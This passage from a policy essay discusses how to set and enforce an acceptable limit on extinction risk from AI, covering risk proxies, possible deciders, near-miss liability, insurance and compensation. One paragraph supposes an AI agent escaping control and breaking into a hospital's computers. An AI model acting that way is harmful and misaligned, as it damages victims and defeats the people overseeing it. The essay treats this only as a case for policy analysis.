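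Campos and colleagues propose using two kinds of measurable proxies for risk. One tracks a danger, such as a model's score on hacking tests, and the other tracks how well the safeguards work. Experts break a possible disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. They then work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability to keep the risk below the limit. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test called Cybench would need a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If a company couldn't meet that requirement, it would have to stop development until it could.

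An inspector could check proxies for risk, such as the score and the security. But if the experts' estimate of the danger were ten times too low, every company could obey the rule while running ten times the permitted risk. Experts can estimate the risk of hacking from records of real attacks, but nobody has ever observed AI causing extinction. Proxies are therefore better for limiting ordinary disasters than for showing that an extinction risk is below one in 100 million.

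### Who could decide

The table compares five possible deciders by whether the people exposed to the risk have a say, whether the decider has adequate information, and whether it can enforce its decision.

| Decider | Voice for the people exposed | Information | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Almost none | Best technical knowledge, but a stake in the answer | Only over itself |
| National regulator | Indirect, for its own citizens | Good if it can hire experts and compel disclosure | Within its own country or market |
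| Legislature or referendum | Through elections or a direct vote, for its own citizens | Often limited | Strong, but only within its own country |
| Citizens' assembly | A small random sample, possibly from the whole world | Good if the briefings are balanced | None |
| International body | Through governments, including those without AI companies | Depends on inspections | Weak unless the United States and China cooperate |

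Developers don't usually claim the right to set the limit alone. After Trump's executive order in June 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Associated Press, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, 2026). But until those institutions set a limit, each company effectively sets its own whenever it releases a model.

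A national regulator could force companies to share what they know, but it may depend on those companies for expertise or give way to a government that wants to win the AI race. Secrecy makes both problems worse. The White House has to protect some details about weapons and hacking, but it could publish a level of acceptable risk without helping attackers.

Legislatures have more authority to make a choice about values. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had been important to their vote. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what Congress will do with this mandate and that states may move faster. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both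 parties support compulsory risk frameworks for the most advanced models, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump remains president.

Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These measures show that direct votes on AI are practical, but they are weak evidence of how much extinction risk people would accept, because a voter might have been worried about electricity use, water use or superintelligence. A referendum on acceptable risk would need a question specifically about that risk, and voters would need time to learn about it.

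A citizens' assembly gives a few people that time. Ireland convened 99 randomly chosen citizens to hear evidence on abortion, and in 2018 voters approved a constitutional change similar to the one the assembly had recommended. An assembly of 100 people drawn by lottery from the whole world would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. But the large shift in opinion after a single talk at Harvard suggests that the choice of speakers could sway the result. A hundred people also can't consent for everyone else, so an assembly is better suited to recommending a limit than to imposing one.

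In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, international management was the most popular choice, and voters were warier of national governments than the experts were. An international body could work somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China can each veto the council's actions, so the body would need their agreement to restrain their companies.

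The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and "strong public buy-in". Requiring both means that scientists can't decide alone how much danger the public should accept, and a popular vote can't override serious doubts about safety. But the statement doesn't specify how strong public support must be, or which countries' publics count. If 70% of Americans supported development and most people elsewhere opposed it, an American company might think it had met the second condition.

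### Countries that bear the risk without hosting developers

About four fifths of humanity, or 6.5 billion people, live outside the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Their governments can restrict how companies sell AI to their citizens, but a disaster in a laboratory abroad could still kill those citizens. The EU has more influence than most because companies want access to its large market, though a company could train a dangerous system without selling it there. The Netherlands has influence because a Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, while Malawi has neither a large market nor a supplier that AI companies depend on.

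International law offers these countries a principle but little practical help. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged farms across the border in the United States. An arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay, and ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. By analogy, the United States would owe other countries protection from its AI companies. But the tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which people at risk of extinction can't produce until it is too late.

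Countries without AI developers could still demand a seat on any body that sets the limit, access to its safety findings, and a share of the benefits. They would have more power as a group, especially if the group included major markets and suppliers of chip-making equipment.

### Liability and insurance

Ordinary liability law discourages carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause. After extinction, no one would be left to bring or hear a lawsuit, so the threat of one gives a developer little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

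The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does limited damage, but the way it escaped control shows it could have done far worse. A court would make the developer compensate the hospital and also pay punitive damages for the larger disaster it had risked. Courts usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might qualify under his proposal.

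The punitive damages would have to be very large. Let *U* be the expected harm from disasters after which nobody could collect damages, and let *q* be the probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. For the company to bear the full expected cost, the punitive damages in each such case would have to be *U*/*q*.

Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of a near miss that does $100 million in damage. If each life is worth $10 million, losing all 8.3 billion people would cost $83 quadrillion. The expected cost of extinction, *U*, is then $83 billion, and dividing it by the 10% chance of a near miss gives punitive damages of $830 billion. At an extinction risk of one in 100,000, they would be $8.3 trillion, about four times Anthropic's possible stock-market value. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should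 rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and $830 billion is 8,300 times the $100 million in compensation here.

Weil's proposal could still make companies more careful about smaller disasters, and it would reward them for fixing problems before anyone got hurt. But it can't put a full price on an extinction risk of 1%. It also depends on near misses happening first, so it would do nothing about a system that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe.

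Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous models. If no insurer would cover a model at any price, the developer couldn't release it.

However, every insurance policy has a ceiling. US nuclear operators share cover of about $16 billion per accident, which is enough for 1,600 deaths at $10 million a life. If AI cover had the same ceiling, an insurer would charge as much for a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as for a 1% chance of a million, because it would pay out $16 billion either way. It would charge nothing for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to claim.

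### Payment in advance

Compensation for a risk of extinction has to be paid in advance, and nobody could afford it if the risk were substantial. If each life is valued at $10 million, compensating everyone for a 1% risk would cost $830 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output.

Under a strict limit such as Russell's one in 100 million a year, each person would be owed only ten cents a year, and the total would be $830 million, which a large AI company could afford. Payment in advance is therefore realistic only when the risk is already very small, so it can't replace a limit.

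If a scheme paid a Malawian farmer a fraction of what it paid a Californian for the same chance of death, it would put a lower price on his life because he is poorer. Paying everyone the American price avoids this, though it may seem too generous because people in poorer countries accept less money for the same danger.

Developers could also share their gains. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extremely large future profits. A public fund could instead own shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, much as Alaska's oil-funded one has paid residents since 1982. Either scheme would help meet Hansson's condition that a system of risks should benefit everyone exposed to it. A fund could start paying before anyone built superintelligence, whereas a windfall clause would pay only if the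 gamble succeeded. Neither would make the gamble acceptable to people who would refuse it however much they were paid.

Governments could also tax developers to pay for safety research. This would leave less money for dividends, but it could lower the danger itself. In Jones's simulations, the best level of such spending averaged 8% of GDP, which suggests that it could be worth spending far more than AI companies would choose to.

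### The case against strict limits

A strict limit could lead to more deaths by delaying new treatments. If advanced AI could prevent just 1% of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, each year of delay would mean 620,000 more deaths. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0075 percentage points.

The lives lost to delay are a serious objection to an extremely strict limit. Lowering a one-off risk from one in a million to one in 100 million would save about 8,200 lives in expectation, far fewer than would be lost in a year's delay. But the objection is weak if the risk is as high as many researchers think. Lowering a 1% risk to 0.5% would save about 42 million lives in expectation, enough to justify decades of delay at the same yearly loss.

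Critics also warn that a strict limit in one country would help less careful developers elsewhere. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if American companies build superintelligence first and 20% if a foreign rival does, and the rival has a 10% chance of being first. The total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%, or 11%. A strict American limit might cut the American companies' risk to 1% but slow them so much that the rival's chance of being first rose to 50%. The total would then be 10.5%, and if the rival's chance rose above about 53%, the limit would increase the total risk. A looser limit of 3% that also bound the rival would reduce the total to 3%.
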